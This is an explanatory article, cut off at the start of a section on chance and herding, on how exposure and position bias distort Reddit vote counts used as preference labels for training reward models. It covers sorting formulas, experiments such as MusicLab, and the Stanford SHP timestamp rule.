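# Correcting Exposure and Position Bias When Turning Vote Counts into Preference Labels

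## How votes become preference labels, and how visibility enters the count

Many websites let readers vote on other people's writing and use the votes to decide what to show first. AI developers also use these votes as training data. When two people write a story from the same idea and one story gets more votes, a dataset builder can record that readers preferred it, and this record is called a *preference label*. Developers use large collections of these labels to train a *reward model*, which takes a text and returns a number for how good people would find it. They then use that number to choose between machine-written texts or to train the model that writes them.

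A vote count depends on how many people saw a text as well as how much they liked it. A text that was posted early or sits near the top of the page can collect more votes than a better text that few people saw. This distortion is called *exposure bias*, and the part caused by a text's place in a list is called *position bias*. Clicks on search results are biased in the same way, and many of the statistical remedies come from research on search.

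The main case here is r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where one user posts a story idea and others reply with stories. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the forum has 18.9 million subscribers and over one million stories. Several writers often answer the same prompt, so the forum provides ready-made comparisons for creative writing, which has no answer key.

### From two scores to a label

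Suppose two writers answer the same prompt. Story A ends with a score of 40, and story B, posted later, ends with 30. The *score* is the number a site shows for a text, usually upvotes minus downvotes. The crudest way to make a label is to call the higher-scoring story "chosen" and the other "rejected", which here puts A above B. A prompt with *n* stories yields up to *n*(*n* − 1)/2 such pairs, so a modest number of prompts can produce a large dataset. Dataset builders usually filter the pairs. Stanford's dataset of Reddit preferences, for instance, keeps a pair only when the later comment has the higher score.

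The reward model reads each story separately and gives it a number *r*. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, turns the gap between two such numbers into a probability that readers prefer one story to the other. That probability is σ(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>). Training adjusts the model to make this loss small, on average, over all pairs:

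$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

If the model gives both stories the same number, the probability is one half and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the chosen story's number is two points higher than the other's, and rises to 2.13 if it is two points lower. Training on this pair therefore pushes the model to give higher numbers to texts like A and lower numbers to texts like B.

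The loss uses only the order of the two stories. It doesn't include their scores of 40 and 30 or who saw which story, and a wrong label affects the model as much as a right one. Random mistakes would partly cancel over thousands of pairs, but mistakes due to visibility may not, because early posting plausibly correlates with features of the text. For example, a story that its author finished in twenty minutes will tend to be short and simply built, and a model trained on raw counts could learn to reward both traits.

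### Exposure times quality

The scores don't account for how many readers saw each story. Story A got 40 votes because 1,000 readers saw it and 4% upvoted it. Story B got 30 votes because only 500 readers saw it, but 6% upvoted it. A still ranks higher by raw count, even though a larger share of B's readers upvoted it.

In general, the expected score of story *i* is its *exposure* *N*, the number of potential voters who actually saw it, times its *quality* *q*, the rate at which those people upvote it:

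$$\mathbb{E}[S_i] = N_i \times q_i$$

(On a site with downvotes, the second factor is strictly the upvote rate minus the downvote rate. The example leaves downvotes out.)

Real counts vary around these expected scores. If readers vote independently, B will finish ahead of A by luck about one time in ten. With ten times as many readers for each story, the expected scores are 400 and 300, so luck almost never reverses the order and the raw count picks the wrong story almost every time. Sampling noise fades as votes accumulate, but exposure bias remains, so the label looks more certain while still being biased.

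Exposure itself has three ingredients: how long the story has been online, how many people visit in that time, and how far down the list they have to go to find it. Cut the life of the thread into short intervals *t*. Let *a*<sub>t</sub> be the number of people who open the thread in interval *t*, *k*<sub>i</sub>(*t*) the story's place in the list at that moment, and *p*<sub>k</sub> the probability that a visitor sees the story in place *k*. Then

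$$N_i = \sum_{t} a_t \, p_{k_i(t)}$$

where the sum starts when the author posts the story.

The same gap in exposure can have different causes. Suppose 1,000 people open the thread before B is posted and another 1,000 open it afterwards, and half of the visitors see any story that is up when they visit. A then has 1,000 readers and B has 500, only because A was posted first. Now suppose B is posted a minute after A, 1,250 people visit, and 80% of them see A at the top of the list while 40% see B further down. The exposures are again 1,000 and 500, but position accounts for nearly all of the gap. A correction based only on posting times could help in the first case but would do little in the second.

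The size of a story's audience depends more on the prompt than on the story. Reddit ranks prompts, like other posts, by a "hot" formula that combines score with age. According to mitodl's *Sorting*, a developers' guide to the site's orderings, a post needs ten times the score to rank level with one 12.5 hours newer. Most prompts therefore move down the forum's front page within a day or so, and a story posted after the prompt's peak has fewer potential readers, however good it is.

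The equation rests on an idea from research on web search, the *examination hypothesis*: to click on a result, a user must first look at it and then find it relevant. *Micro-Browsing Models for Search Snippets* (2018) credits the idea to Richardson and colleagues and its formal version to Craswell and colleagues. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, write it as a product, the probability that a user examines a given rank times the probability of a click once the user has examined the result. For votes on stories the product becomes

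$$P(\text{upvote on } i \text{ in place } k) = P(\text{seen} \mid k) \times P(\text{upvote} \mid \text{seen}, i) = p_k \, q_i$$

Adding this up over all visitors gives back the score equation.

The product form assumes that whether people see a story depends on its position, not its text, and that those who see it decide whether to upvote based on the text, regardless of position. Neither assumption holds exactly for fiction. A reader may stop after the opening paragraph, so "seen" is a matter of degree, and people who scroll to the twentieth story may be more generous or more critical than those who stop at the second. The stories higher on the page can also affect whether a reader continues. Some search models let examination depend on what the user has already clicked and how relevant it was, and someone who has just finished two long, satisfying stories may well close the page. Still,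 the simple product is a sensible starting point, and it makes the missing quantity easy to name.

A vote count doesn't show exposure, the number of people who viewed the item. Five votes may come from 5 viewers or from 500. Stoddard (2015) points out in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* that nobody outside Reddit or Hacker News can observe the people who viewed a link on the site and did not vote.

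A good label should reflect the score each text would get if the same number of people saw every text and the site showed no scores. Stoddard defines quality as this score, and the word has that meaning below. If 1,000 people read each text, A would get 40 votes on average and B 60, so the correct label puts B first. An experimenter could measure quality directly by shuffling the list for each visitor and hiding the scores. Reddit's normal pages do neither, so anyone using its votes has to estimate quality.

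Quality in this sense is specific to a particular audience. Most readers who enjoy a story never vote on it, so *q* reflects both how many readers like a story and how many of those bother to vote. Fein and colleagues add that social motives partly drive upvoting, and that Reddit's users skew male, educated and middle-aged. Equalising exposure corrects none of these effects. It gives a fair count of what this audience upvotes, which may not match what an editor would call good writing.

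The definition requires hidden scores because of *herding*, in which voters follow the score on display. Herding and exposure bias both help a leading text pull further ahead, but exposure changes how many people see a text, while herding changes how they vote once they have seen it. According to its documentation, the label in Stanford's dataset may differ from the result of independent voting, since Reddit's scores are public and a high score attracts further upvotes. Correcting for exposure does not remove this effect. Dividing A's 40 votes by its 1,000 readers gives 4%, but if the displayed score prompted some of those votes, A's true quality is lower. The two effects are also hard to separate on a live site. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, cast random votes on Reddit and attributed the changes in final scores to herding, but an extra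 vote on Reddit can also move a text up or down the list, which changes how many people see it.

### How Reddit orders the stories

Stories on r/WritingPrompts are top-level comments (direct replies to the prompt). Reddit ranks each comment against its siblings, as Glenski and Weninger explain, so the stories under a prompt compete for position. By default the site displays only the top 200 comments. Few prompts probably draw that many stories, but readers also miss any stories ranked below the point where they stop scrolling.

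The plainest ordering is "top", which sorts comments by score. It favours early comments, as a LessWrong post, *new best comment sorting system*, explains, because people see those first and they have had longer to gather votes. In 2009 Reddit introduced an alternative under the name "best". It follows a proposal by Miller, in *How Not To Sort By Average Rating*, to rank items by a cautious estimate of the share of votes that are upvotes. If a comment has *n* votes and a fraction *p̂* of them are upvotes, its rank depends on the lower end of a confidence interval that the statistician Edwin Wilson worked out in 1927:

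$$W = \frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} - z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

The constant *z* sets the degree of caution. In *The confidence sort in pure Python (from Reddit's codebase)*, amix (2016) gives it as 1.28, which corresponds to a one-sided confidence level of 90%.

Randall Munroe, the cartoonist behind *xkcd*, announced the change on Reddit's blog with an example that Stack Overflow's *Alternate Sorting Orders* (2009) reproduces. A comment with 10 upvotes and 1 downvote can rank above one with 40 upvotes and 20 downvotes, while a comment with a single upvote stays near the bottom until more people have voted. The formula gives the three comments scores of 0.74, 0.59 and 0.38. Under "top", the comment with 40 upvotes would rank first, with a net score of 20 against 9 and 1. So a late comment can rise under "best", provided that the comments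 above it have drawn downvotes.

The formula does not correct for exposure, though. Its *n* counts only votes, not readers who saw a story and moved on, so the difference between A's 4% and B's 6% does not affect the score. When a story has no downvotes, the formula reduces to *n*/(*n* + *z*²), which depends only on the number of votes and rises with it. That gives A 0.96 and B 0.95, so the story that more people saw stays ahead. A single downvote on A would lower its score to 0.92 and put B first, while the hundreds of readers who didn't vote have no effect on the order.

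Votes and position also reinforce each other. *A decade later, Reddit's comment sorting still fails to do its job* (2019) describes this loop, noting that more people see a comment at the top and few if any see one at the bottom. In the example, suppose neither A nor B draws any downvotes, so B can overtake A only by passing its vote total. For each visitor who opens the thread, A gains on average 0.04 × *p*<sub>A</sub> votes and B gains 0.06 × *p*<sub>B</sub>, where *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> are the chances that the visitor sees each story in its current place. B closes the gap only if *p*<sub>B</sub> is more than two thirds of *p*<sub>A</sub>. If *p*<sub>B</sub> is below that threshold, A's lead keeps growing for as long as people visit, even though B gets 50% more votes per view.

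The developers of Lemmy, an open-source alternative to Reddit, rejected the "best" formula because it ignores time. They write in *Trending / Hot / Best Sorting algorithm* that early comments therefore collect the upvotes and newer ones stay at the bottom, especially in smaller communities.

Readers can also choose another order. Educative's *read posts and comments* lists eight orders that Reddit's programming interface accepts, including "new", "old", "controversial" and "random". Two people who open the thread at the same moment may therefore see a story in different positions. Random order would break the loop, but only for the votes of people who use it. The formula may also be out of date. According to Sherwood News' *reddit is quietly changing the way its homepage works*, Reddit stopped publishing its code in 2017 and has released almost nothing since about how its voting system has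 changed.

### What the public record holds

Researchers often collect Reddit comments with PRAW, a Python library for the site's programming interface. PRAW's *Comment* page lists the fields typically returned for each comment: the text, the author, the time of posting, the current score, whether it has been edited, and which post or comment it replies to. The list, which may be incomplete according to the page, does not include views or position. It also does not separate upvotes from downvotes, so an outsider cannot recompute even the final "best" order from these fields. The score itself is somewhat approximate. In 2014 Reddit replaced its public vote totals with what Glenski and Weninger call a "semi-accurate points system".

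The score also does not show whether 40 votes came in the first hour from the top of the page or over three days from the middle of it. A *vote history*, which records when votes arrived and where the text was on the page at the time, would show this, but an outsider can build one only by checking the page repeatedly while people are still voting. Stoddard did this for links, recording votes and positions every ten minutes. It is too late to do it for the old stories that make up most of the r/WritingPrompts archive.

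Engadget's *Reddit adds analytics and drafts for comments* reports that Reddit now shows users view counts for their comments, along with upvotes and the ratio of upvotes to downvotes. If the writers of A and B both shared those figures, anyone could divide 40 by 1,000 for A and 30 by 500 for B and, herding aside, label the pair correctly. The public data contains only the two scores and two posting times. Those would be the same if only 400 people had seen A and 10% of them had upvoted it, in which case A would be the better story.

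## Experiments and natural experiments on how far visibility moves votes

A researcher who controls a list can measure the effect of position by showing the same items to similar people in different orders. Several teams have done this with songs and science news. Outsiders can't reorder the items on live sites, so others have used browsing logs, chance differences in timing and independent judgments. Almost everything they studied is quicker to take in than a short story, which limits how directly the results apply to r/WritingPrompts.

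### Songs and science news in shuffled lists

MusicLab was a website where visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, recruited 14,341 participants, mostly through a site for teenagers, and split them at random into groups. In eight of the groups, called "worlds", participants saw how many times earlier members of their own world had downloaded each song. A control group saw no counts, and each member got the songs in a fresh random order, so this group's downloads measure quality in much the sense defined above. Every world began with the same songs, no downloads and a similar mix of people, so if a song did well in one world and badly in another, the only possible causes were luck and the feedback that amplified it.

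Salganik and colleagues ran this design twice. In the grid version, each participant saw the songs in a random arrangement, so a high download count could attract people but couldn't improve a song's position. In the column version, the eight worlds listed the songs from most to least downloaded. In both versions, downloads were more unequal than in the control group, and a song's success varied more from one world to the next. The effect was larger in the column version. Songs that did best in the control group rarely failed and the worst rarely succeeded, but almost any other result was possible.

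A Reddit thread resembles one of these worlds, and a dataset builder makes labels from that single history. For songs of middling quality, another run could easily have reversed such labels.

The column version combined displayed counts with a popularity ranking, and no group saw the ranking without the counts. Salganik and colleagues treated the column as a stronger form of social influence, but people may have just tried the songs at the top. A reanalysis by Krumme and colleagues (2012), which Stoddard summarises, found that social influence changed which songs people chose to hear, but not how likely they were to download a song once they had heard it. This points to an effect on attention, which belongs in exposure *N* rather than the rate *q* in the score equation. Position alone would therefore be a poor measure of exposure, because a high count can draw listeners to a song wherever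 it appears.

The feedback can start even from false popularity. In a later MusicLab experiment with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts (2008, *Leading the Herd Astray*) inverted the songs' apparent popularity, and for most songs the false popularity became real over time.

Lerman and Hogg (2014), in *Leveraging Position Bias to Improve Peer Recommendation*, varied the order of items while hiding all vote counts, a condition that MusicLab lacked. They showed 100 science news items to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to recommend the ones on important topics. Each of the 1,518 participants in the analysis saw one of five orderings. A random ordering served as the control, and the share of its 199 participants who voted for an item measured that item's appeal, which stands in for quality here.

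Appeal varied about fourfold between items. Position mattered at least as much, since an item at the top of the list drew about five times as much attention as one in the middle. The other four orderings produced these results:

| Ordering | Correlation between votes and appeal | Pairs in the right order (rough conversion) |
|---|---|---|
| Most recent vote first | 0.69 and 0.70 | 74–75% |
| Most votes first | 0.53 and 0.56 | 68–69% |
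| One fixed order for everyone | 0.36 | 62% |
| The fixed order reversed | 0.35 | 61% |

The table gives two correlations where Lerman and Hogg tested an ordering twice, with different people. The last column converts each correlation *r* into the chance that a randomly chosen pair of items is in the right order, using the formula ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π. Guessing would score 50%. The formula assumes normally distributed quantities, which votes are not, so the percentages are only a rough guide to how accurate such votes would be as preference labels. The benchmark is also noisy because the control group gave each item only about 19 votes, so the true percentages are probably somewhat higher.

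Under ranking by votes, the closest of these orderings to Reddit's "top", the order had nearly frozen after about 50 participants, and items near the top kept collecting votes because of their position. Among the most appealing quarter of items, votes in the two runs had a correlation of only 0.34, which is statistically compatible with no relationship. Under the most-recent-vote ordering, the correlation was 0.81. A rich-get-richer effect can therefore arise from position alone, without herding.

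In *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, Hogg and Lerman (2014) repeated their task, this time displaying each item's votes so far. To separate the influences on votes, they used the product *p*<sub>k</sub>*q*<sub>i</sub> from the previous section as their model. They estimated both factors from the random-order group, predicted how many votes each item would have received without displayed counts, and compared the prediction with the actual votes.

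Relative to the prediction, items with displayed counts in the top quarter of the range got about twice as many votes as items in the bottom quarter. The corresponding ratio was 3 for appeal and 4 for position, so a weak item in a good position would get about a third more votes than a strong item in a poor one. The ratio for displayed counts is the least certain, because only 165 of about 81,000 displays fell in the top quarter.

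Displayed counts also seemed to change how people voted after reading. Participants voted for 50% of the items they had clicked through to read when counts were hidden, and 66% when counts were visible. Hogg and Lerman compared the same items across the two conditions and concluded that preferences had shifted. However, their comparison doesn't control for differences in who chose to read each item. Participants who clicked on anything opened an average of 4.3 items without counts but only 2.5 with them, so those who still opened a given item may have been more interested in it to begin with.

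If the shift is real, it conflicts with the MusicLab reanalysis, where counts affected only what people sampled. The tasks may explain the difference, since MusicLab's visitors chose songs for themselves while the Mechanical Turk workers picked items to recommend to others. Hogg and Lerman expect popularity to work differently in the two settings. An upvote on a story is arguably closer to a recommendation, so this kind of herding probably affects Reddit.

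Even so, the counts made votes more unequal without clearly worsening the ranking. The correlation with appeal fell from 0.45 to 0.34 in the fixed order and rose from 0.77 to 0.79 under most-recent-vote ordering, but neither change was statistically significant. Herding may therefore be less of a problem for a label that uses only the order of two scores than for a filter that treats a wide score gap as proof of a clear preference.

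### Live sites: browsing logs and starting pages

Paid workers shown a new list of 100 items may behave differently from people browsing for pleasure. Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017) studied ordinary browsing in *Consumers and Curators*. For a year from August 2015, a browser extension logged every click, page load and vote that 309 volunteers made on Reddit while signed in. They were about four times as likely to interact with the post at rank 1 as with the post at rank 10. They changed the sort order in only 3% of page loads, so the default order determined most of what they saw.

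The fourfold figure reflects both position and appeal, because Reddit had already moved well-liked posts to the top. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) reports that on a platform for short work shifts, the rate at which users marked a listing as a favourite fell by about 10 percentage points from position 1 to position 16. The platform had not randomised the ranking, so this figure also mixes the two effects.

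Reddit's page break gives cleaner evidence. At the time, Reddit showed 25 posts per page by default, and browsing in the logs dropped sharply between ranks 25 and 26. Posts on either side of the break should be almost equally appealing, so most of the drop must come from the extra click needed to reach the next page. Part of the drop comes from a slight rise in browsing just before rank 25, perhaps because some people work upwards from the bottom of a page. Lerman and Hogg saw a similar rise at the end of their list.

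Stoddard used a page break on Hacker News to approximate an experiment. Hacker News is a link-sharing site for programmers, where users can upvote links but not downvote them. A link enters the main ranking once it passes a minimum score, and each page of the ranking holds 30 links. Stoddard selected links that entered with exactly 3 upvotes within 30 minutes of submission. These links had nearly identical records, so the page each one started on depended largely on how strong its competitors happened to be at that moment.

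Links that started on the first, second and third pages finished with medians of 35, 5 and 4 upvotes and means of 57, 20 and 4. Labeling by final score would usually have marked the link that happened to start on an earlier page as preferred.

The links aren't perfectly matched. Hacker News ranks a link by its votes discounted for its age, and under the formula Stoddard gives, a link that gathers 3 upvotes in 5 minutes has a ranking score about 39% higher than one that takes half an hour. If faster links also tend to be better, some of the gap reflects quality. Quiet hours could bias the comparison the other way, since a new link then faces weaker competition and starts higher, but fewer people are around to vote for it. With controls for the time and day of submission, Stoddard estimates the first-page advantage at 57 upvotes. That equals the first-page mean, which would imply an average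 of zero on page two, where the average is actually 20, so the medians are safer to rely on.

The sevenfold gap in medians includes the feedback between votes and position, and possibly herding. A correction based only on starting position would therefore miss much of what happens afterwards, and we can't use the gap to estimate how much more often people see the first page.

Reposts are another natural experiment, because the same content is submitted again under different conditions. Stoddard cites a 2013 study by Gilbert, who found that more than half of the popular images on Reddit had been submitted before and ignored. This finding doesn't measure the size of the bias, because it covers only images that eventually succeeded, and a repost may have a better title or come at a better time. But it does make a low score weak evidence against a text, which matters because in many preference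 pairs the "rejected" text is simply the one with the lower score.

### Early answers on Stack Exchange

Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, sorts answers by votes and displays each answer's score. An answer's position therefore varies with its displayed score, and outside researchers can't randomise either. In *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019) tried to separate position bias from herding statistically on three of the sites. For each question, they found when its answers had received the first 5% of their eventual votes. They then estimated how an answer's score and position at that point affected its later votes, and repeated the analysis with cut-offs up to 30%.

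A good answer attracts votes both before and after the cut-off, so in an ordinary regression early votes would appear to cause later ones even if every voter ignored the score. Dev and colleagues therefore used an *instrumental variable*, something that shifts the suspected cause (early votes) but is unrelated to the hidden factor (the answer's quality). They chose how early the answer came, measured by the delay after the question and by the order in which answers arrived. An answer posted an hour before its competitors has an extra hour to collect votes, however good it is.

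The calculation has two steps. One regression predicts each answer's early score and position from its timing. Another then relates the later votes to these predictions instead of the actual values. Both also include the answerer's reputation on the site. If timing has nothing to do with quality, neither do the predictions, and the result is a causal effect. The estimates for the 5% cut-off are:

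| Site | Early votes, ordinary regression | Early votes, instrumental variable | Position, ordinary regression | Position, instrumental variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.803 | 0.442 | 0.215 | 0.401 |
| Math | 0.802 | 0.359 | 0.470 | 0.483 |
| Superuser (computing) | 1.814 | 0.800 | 0.842 | 1.209 |

According to these estimates, ordinary regression overstates the effect of early votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. It understates the effect of position by a factor of 1.9 on the English site, the largest gap, and about 1.4 on Superuser, while on Math the two methods nearly agree. These ratios compare the two methods' estimates, so 1.9 doesn't mean that a better position nearly doubles an answer's votes.

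The accuracy of the estimates depends on whether timing is a valid instrument. The data confirm that timing shifts early votes and position. A valid instrument also requires that timing affect later votes only through early votes and position, and that timing and later votes have no common cause. Dev and colleagues argue for both assumptions but acknowledge that neither can be tested.

One good reason for doubt is that experts may answer faster, and reputation measures expertise only roughly, as Dev and colleagues admit. Another is that people who answer late can usually read the existing answers first, and may post only if they have something better to add.

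A more serious problem with order of arrival is that it is correlated with audience size, which directly affects later votes. A seventh answer exists only if a question attracts at least seven, and questions with many answers tend to have many readers. Dev and colleagues control for a question's popularity when they study the influence of reputation, but not in this analysis.

The signs of the position estimates add to the doubt. Dev and colleagues number positions from 1 at the top, so a bias towards the top should produce negative coefficients, but all of theirs are positive. Taken literally, the estimates mean that answers further down the list gained more votes later on, as one would expect if a high position number mainly indicated a busy question. They may have reversed the scale before fitting, which would remove this objection but not the one about audience size. The study has only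 two instruments for two causes, so it has no extra instrument to use as a partial check.

The finding on early votes is easier to believe, at least in its direction, because quality raises both early and late votes, so an analysis that ignores quality should overstate herding. The position estimates are too uncertain to use as correction factors.

The same instrument would be even weaker on r/WritingPrompts, because quickly written stories are probably shorter and simpler. Timing would then influence later votes through the text itself, which the method has to rule out.

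### Reddit scores against independent judgments

One can ask new people which item they prefer instead of modelling the votes. *GuessTheKarma* (Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues, 2018) did this with an online game. Players saw two images from the same Reddit forum with their titles but not their scores, chose the one they preferred, and then guessed which had scored higher on Reddit. The guessing was mainly to make the game fun, and the preferences served as the benchmark. In about a week, 2,660 people gave 20,674 judgments on 400 pairs, or roughly 50 per pair.

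The image with the higher Reddit score won the majority in 68% of pairs, with a margin of error of 4.6 points. If the majority is right, about a third of labels made from these raw scores would be wrong. The share rose to nearly 90% when one image came from the top 5% of its forum and the other from the bottom half. Glenski and colleagues conclude that differences within the top quarter of scores are not meaningful.

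Both percentages depend on which pairs the game used. Few pairs had very different scores, so the figure of nearly 90% comes from a small sample. Every pair also included at least one image from the top quarter of its forum, because early testers complained that pairs of low-scoring images were too hard to judge. The percentages therefore don't cover pairs of low-scoring items, which are common in Reddit threads.

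Glenski and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to social and ranking effects on Reddit. Their design doesn't establish this, because a higher-scoring image can lose the majority for several other reasons, including chance. If the whole population prefers an image by 55% to 45%, most players in a sample of 50 will prefer the other image about one time in five. Players were often closely divided, and only 10% of pairs had an agreement score above 0.40, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is unanimity. An individual player's preference matched the order of the Reddit scores 54% of the time.

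The players were also a different audience, many of them from a Reddit forum about browser games, and they judged images months or years after the original posting. They had to choose between two images, while Reddit users decide what to look at and whether to vote. An image that many people mildly like can win a forced choice against one that a minority loves, but still get fewer votes on Reddit.

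A perfect correction for exposure would not remove herding or the difference in audience, so much of the 32% disagreement might remain. But the correction might also remove most of it, because position and sampling noise can produce errors on this scale without herding. In Lerman and Hogg's experiment, ranking by votes put roughly 68% of pairs in the right order with all counts hidden. The similarity between that experiment's error rate and the 32% disagreement is probably a coincidence, since the two figures come from very different sets of pairs.

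The GuessTheKarma data could help narrow this down. Many of the images were on Imgur, a hosting site that reports how often people have viewed each one. Glenski and colleagues tested view counts as an alternative to Reddit scores, and most players chose the image with more views in 64.7% of pairs. Dividing each score by its view count would give a rough number of upvotes per view. If that ratio matched the players' choices much more often than the raw score does, exposure would be responsible for much of the disagreement between scores and players. Views from outside Reddit and votes by people who saw only the thumbnail would make the test less accurate.

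### From songs and links to stories in a thread

These studies all point to a large bias, but their ratios can't be used directly to correct votes on r/WritingPrompts. The most obvious difference is reading time. In the Mechanical Turk experiments, most people judged an item by its title and summary, and a typical participant spent about 25 seconds per recommendation. The volunteers in the Reddit browsing study voted on 73% of posts without first opening the content or the comments. A 700-word story takes about three minutes to read and can fill more than a screen, so the tenth story in a thread may be much harder to reach than the tenth headline on a page. If so, visibility falls faster per position for stories than for links. But many prompts attract only a handful of stories, so the first and last are closer together.

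The results for links apply more to prompts than to stories. Two stories under the same prompt share most of its audience, unless one is posted after the prompt has dropped down the page. Comparisons of scores across different prompts would be subject to something like the full Hacker News gap.

Songs are arguably more like fiction, since they take minutes to sample and have no correct answer. But MusicLab could record when visitors listened to a song before deciding whether to download it, whereas Reddit's public data leaves out readers who didn't vote.

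Stack Exchange has the most similar layout, with long replies below a question, sorted by votes and with their scores on display, though answers can be right or wrong in a way that stories can't. The estimated effect of early votes on Superuser is about twice that on the other two sites studied, even though all three have the same software and rules, so an estimate from one community may not hold in another.

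Direct evidence from comment threads would be more useful than these analogies. Stoddard cites Lampe and Resnick (2004), who studied Slashdot, a technology news site whose users moderate each other's comments. They found that many comments never got a fair judgment because of rich-get-richer effects. This shows that the problem occurs in threads, but it doesn't give the probability that a reader views a comment at each position.

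The Reddit browsing logs come closer to the data needed for a correction. The volunteers cast more than four times as many votes on comments as on posts, and the extension recorded both. But Glenski and colleagues plot their curves by rank only for posts, and they describe comment sections as threaded rather than ranked. On r/WritingPrompts, the top-level replies form a ranked list, so matching comment votes to positions in that list would show where stories collect their votes. Estimating viewing probabilities from those votes would still require separating the effect of a high position from the appeal of the stories that reach it.

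## Timestamp rules and what they guarantee

A timestamp rule needs only the scores and posting times that Reddit makes public. It keeps a pair of texts only when the later one has the higher score, and labels that one preferred. The earlier text had more time to collect votes, so a later text that still outscored it was probably better. Dataset builders can apply the rule to millions of comments without knowing how many people saw each one. But the rule gives wrong labels when the later text had more exposure, and it changes which texts are labeled preferred in a reward model's training data.

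### The rule in the Stanford data

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) relies on this rule. It contains 385,563 pairs of top-level comments from 18 subreddits (Reddit's topic forums), with both comments in a pair responding to the same post. Forums on engineering, cooking and baking, along with r/changemyview, supply just over half of the pairs. SHP includes only forums where people value answers for being helpful and where the answers rest on more than personal experience, so it leaves out r/WritingPrompts. Fein and colleagues later applied the same rule to stories from that subreddit.

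Stanford's dataset card, the page that documents the data, gives two incompatible versions of the rule. In the introduction, comment A is preferred to comment B if A was written later and still has the higher score. The list of selection criteria instead requires that A "was written no later than B", so anyone who rebuilt the dataset from that list would keep the wrong pairs, those where the preferred comment had the head start. The `seconds_difference` field shows that the introduction is correct. It records how many seconds after the less preferred comment the preferred one appeared, and it is never negative, so the preferred comment is always the later one, barring ties to the second. In the card's sample record, the preferred comment appeared two seconds after the other and outscored it by 340 to 166.

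Each post must also be a text post from before 2023 with a score of at least 10, no edits and no adult-content flag. Stanford dropped comments by moderators, deleted users and the author of the post. Each remaining comment needs a score of at least 2, or one net upvote from someone else, since Reddit starts every comment at 1. To stop a few huge threads from dominating, Stanford collected at most 50 comments per post, which still allows up to 1,225 pairs per post. Reddit makes it hard to get more than the top 1,000 posts in a forum, so Stanford started from those and searched for the 25 posts most similar to each. The dataset therefore leans towards popular threads.

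The successor, Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, adds answers from Stack Exchange to a larger set of Reddit comments. Its introduction lists 4.8 million preferences in 129 subject areas. The new card repeats the contradictory wording, but the later answer again wins in its sample record. Unlike the original dataset, the Stack Exchange part accepts answers with negative scores, which affects what the rule can guarantee.

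### Why a later winner should be better

Call the earlier text A and the later one B, and leave chance and herding aside, so that each score *S* equals exposure times quality, *N* × *q*. Suppose that B had no more exposure than A, that B has the higher score, and that B's score is positive. Then

$$q_B = \frac{S_B}{N_B} \;\ge\; \frac{S_B}{N_A} \;>\; \frac{S_A}{N_A} = q_A$$

The first inequality holds because dividing a positive number by a larger divisor gives a smaller result. The second holds because B has the higher score. The rule works without view counts because the argument depends only on which exposure is larger.

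The same algebra also says something about how much better B is:

$$\frac{q_B}{q_A} = \frac{S_B}{S_A} \times \frac{N_A}{N_B} \;\ge\; \frac{S_B}{S_A}$$

If B scores 60 against 40 and no more people saw it, its quality is at least 1.5 times A's. (On Reddit one should first subtract the automatic point from each score, which matters only when scores are low.)

The guarantee depends on B's score being positive. Suppose two answers each lose one vote per 100 viewers. If 1,000 people see the earlier one and 500 see the later one, the scores are −10 and −5, and the later answer scores higher only because fewer people saw it. SHP's minimum score of 2 rules this out. In the Stack Exchange part of SHP-2, the guarantee doesn't cover pairs in which both scores are negative.

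The main assumption is that the earlier text had at least as much exposure. The exposure sum from the first section shows what this requires:

$$N_A - N_B = \sum_{t \text{ before B}} a_t\, p_{k_A(t)} \;+\; \sum_{t \text{ after B}} a_t \left( p_{k_A(t)} - p_{k_B(t)} \right)$$

The first sum is A's head start, the number of people who saw A before B was posted, so it can't be negative. The second is the difference in exposure due to A's and B's positions in the list once both are posted. Everyone who could have seen B could also have seen A, so B can get more exposure than A only if it holds the better position for long enough to make up for the head start.

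The assumption looks sound on average, but the proof requires the right order of exposure in each pair. *Talking to the crowd* (Jaech, Zayats and colleagues, 2015) notes that early comments on Reddit are more likely to end with high scores. In Reddit's mental-health forums, *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation* (2024) found that earlier comments tended to get more upvotes even though the earliest ones were of lower quality. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) treats an answer's age as a confounder on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, because earlier answers accumulate votes mechanically.

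### When more people see the later text

Suppose A and B appear about a minute apart and 2,500 people then open the thread. B happens to be at the top, where 80% of visitors (2,000 people) see it, and A is further down, where 40% (1,000 people) do. If 3% of B's viewers and 4% of A's upvote, the scores are 60 and 40. The rule labels B preferred, although A is the better text. At these positions, each additional visitor adds an average of 0.024 votes to B and only 0.016 to A, so B's lead tends to grow.

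The label can be wrong when a later text rises for reasons other than readers liking it more. A few lucky early votes could be enough, or a stray downvote on A when Reddit sorts by "best". If the later text rises because readers like it more, the label is correct even if that text ends up with more viewers.

This kind of error occurs only when most of the audience arrives after B. *Identifying the social signals that drive online discussions* (2017), a study of several Reddit communities, found that the importance of a comment's timing differs between them. It gives the example of r/AskReddit, where posts often stay on Reddit's front page for a day or more and may draw several waves of readers and new votes. In a thread like that, only a small part of the audience arrives during a one-hour head start, and position determines most of a comment's exposure. SHP's top posts of all time probably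 include many such threads.

The gap between posting times matters for the same reason. If B appeared five hours after A, A's head start is probably large, and B would need a much better position to overcome it. The raspberry comments were posted two seconds apart, so the head start is close to zero and posting order gives no useful information about which had more viewers.

### Chance and herding

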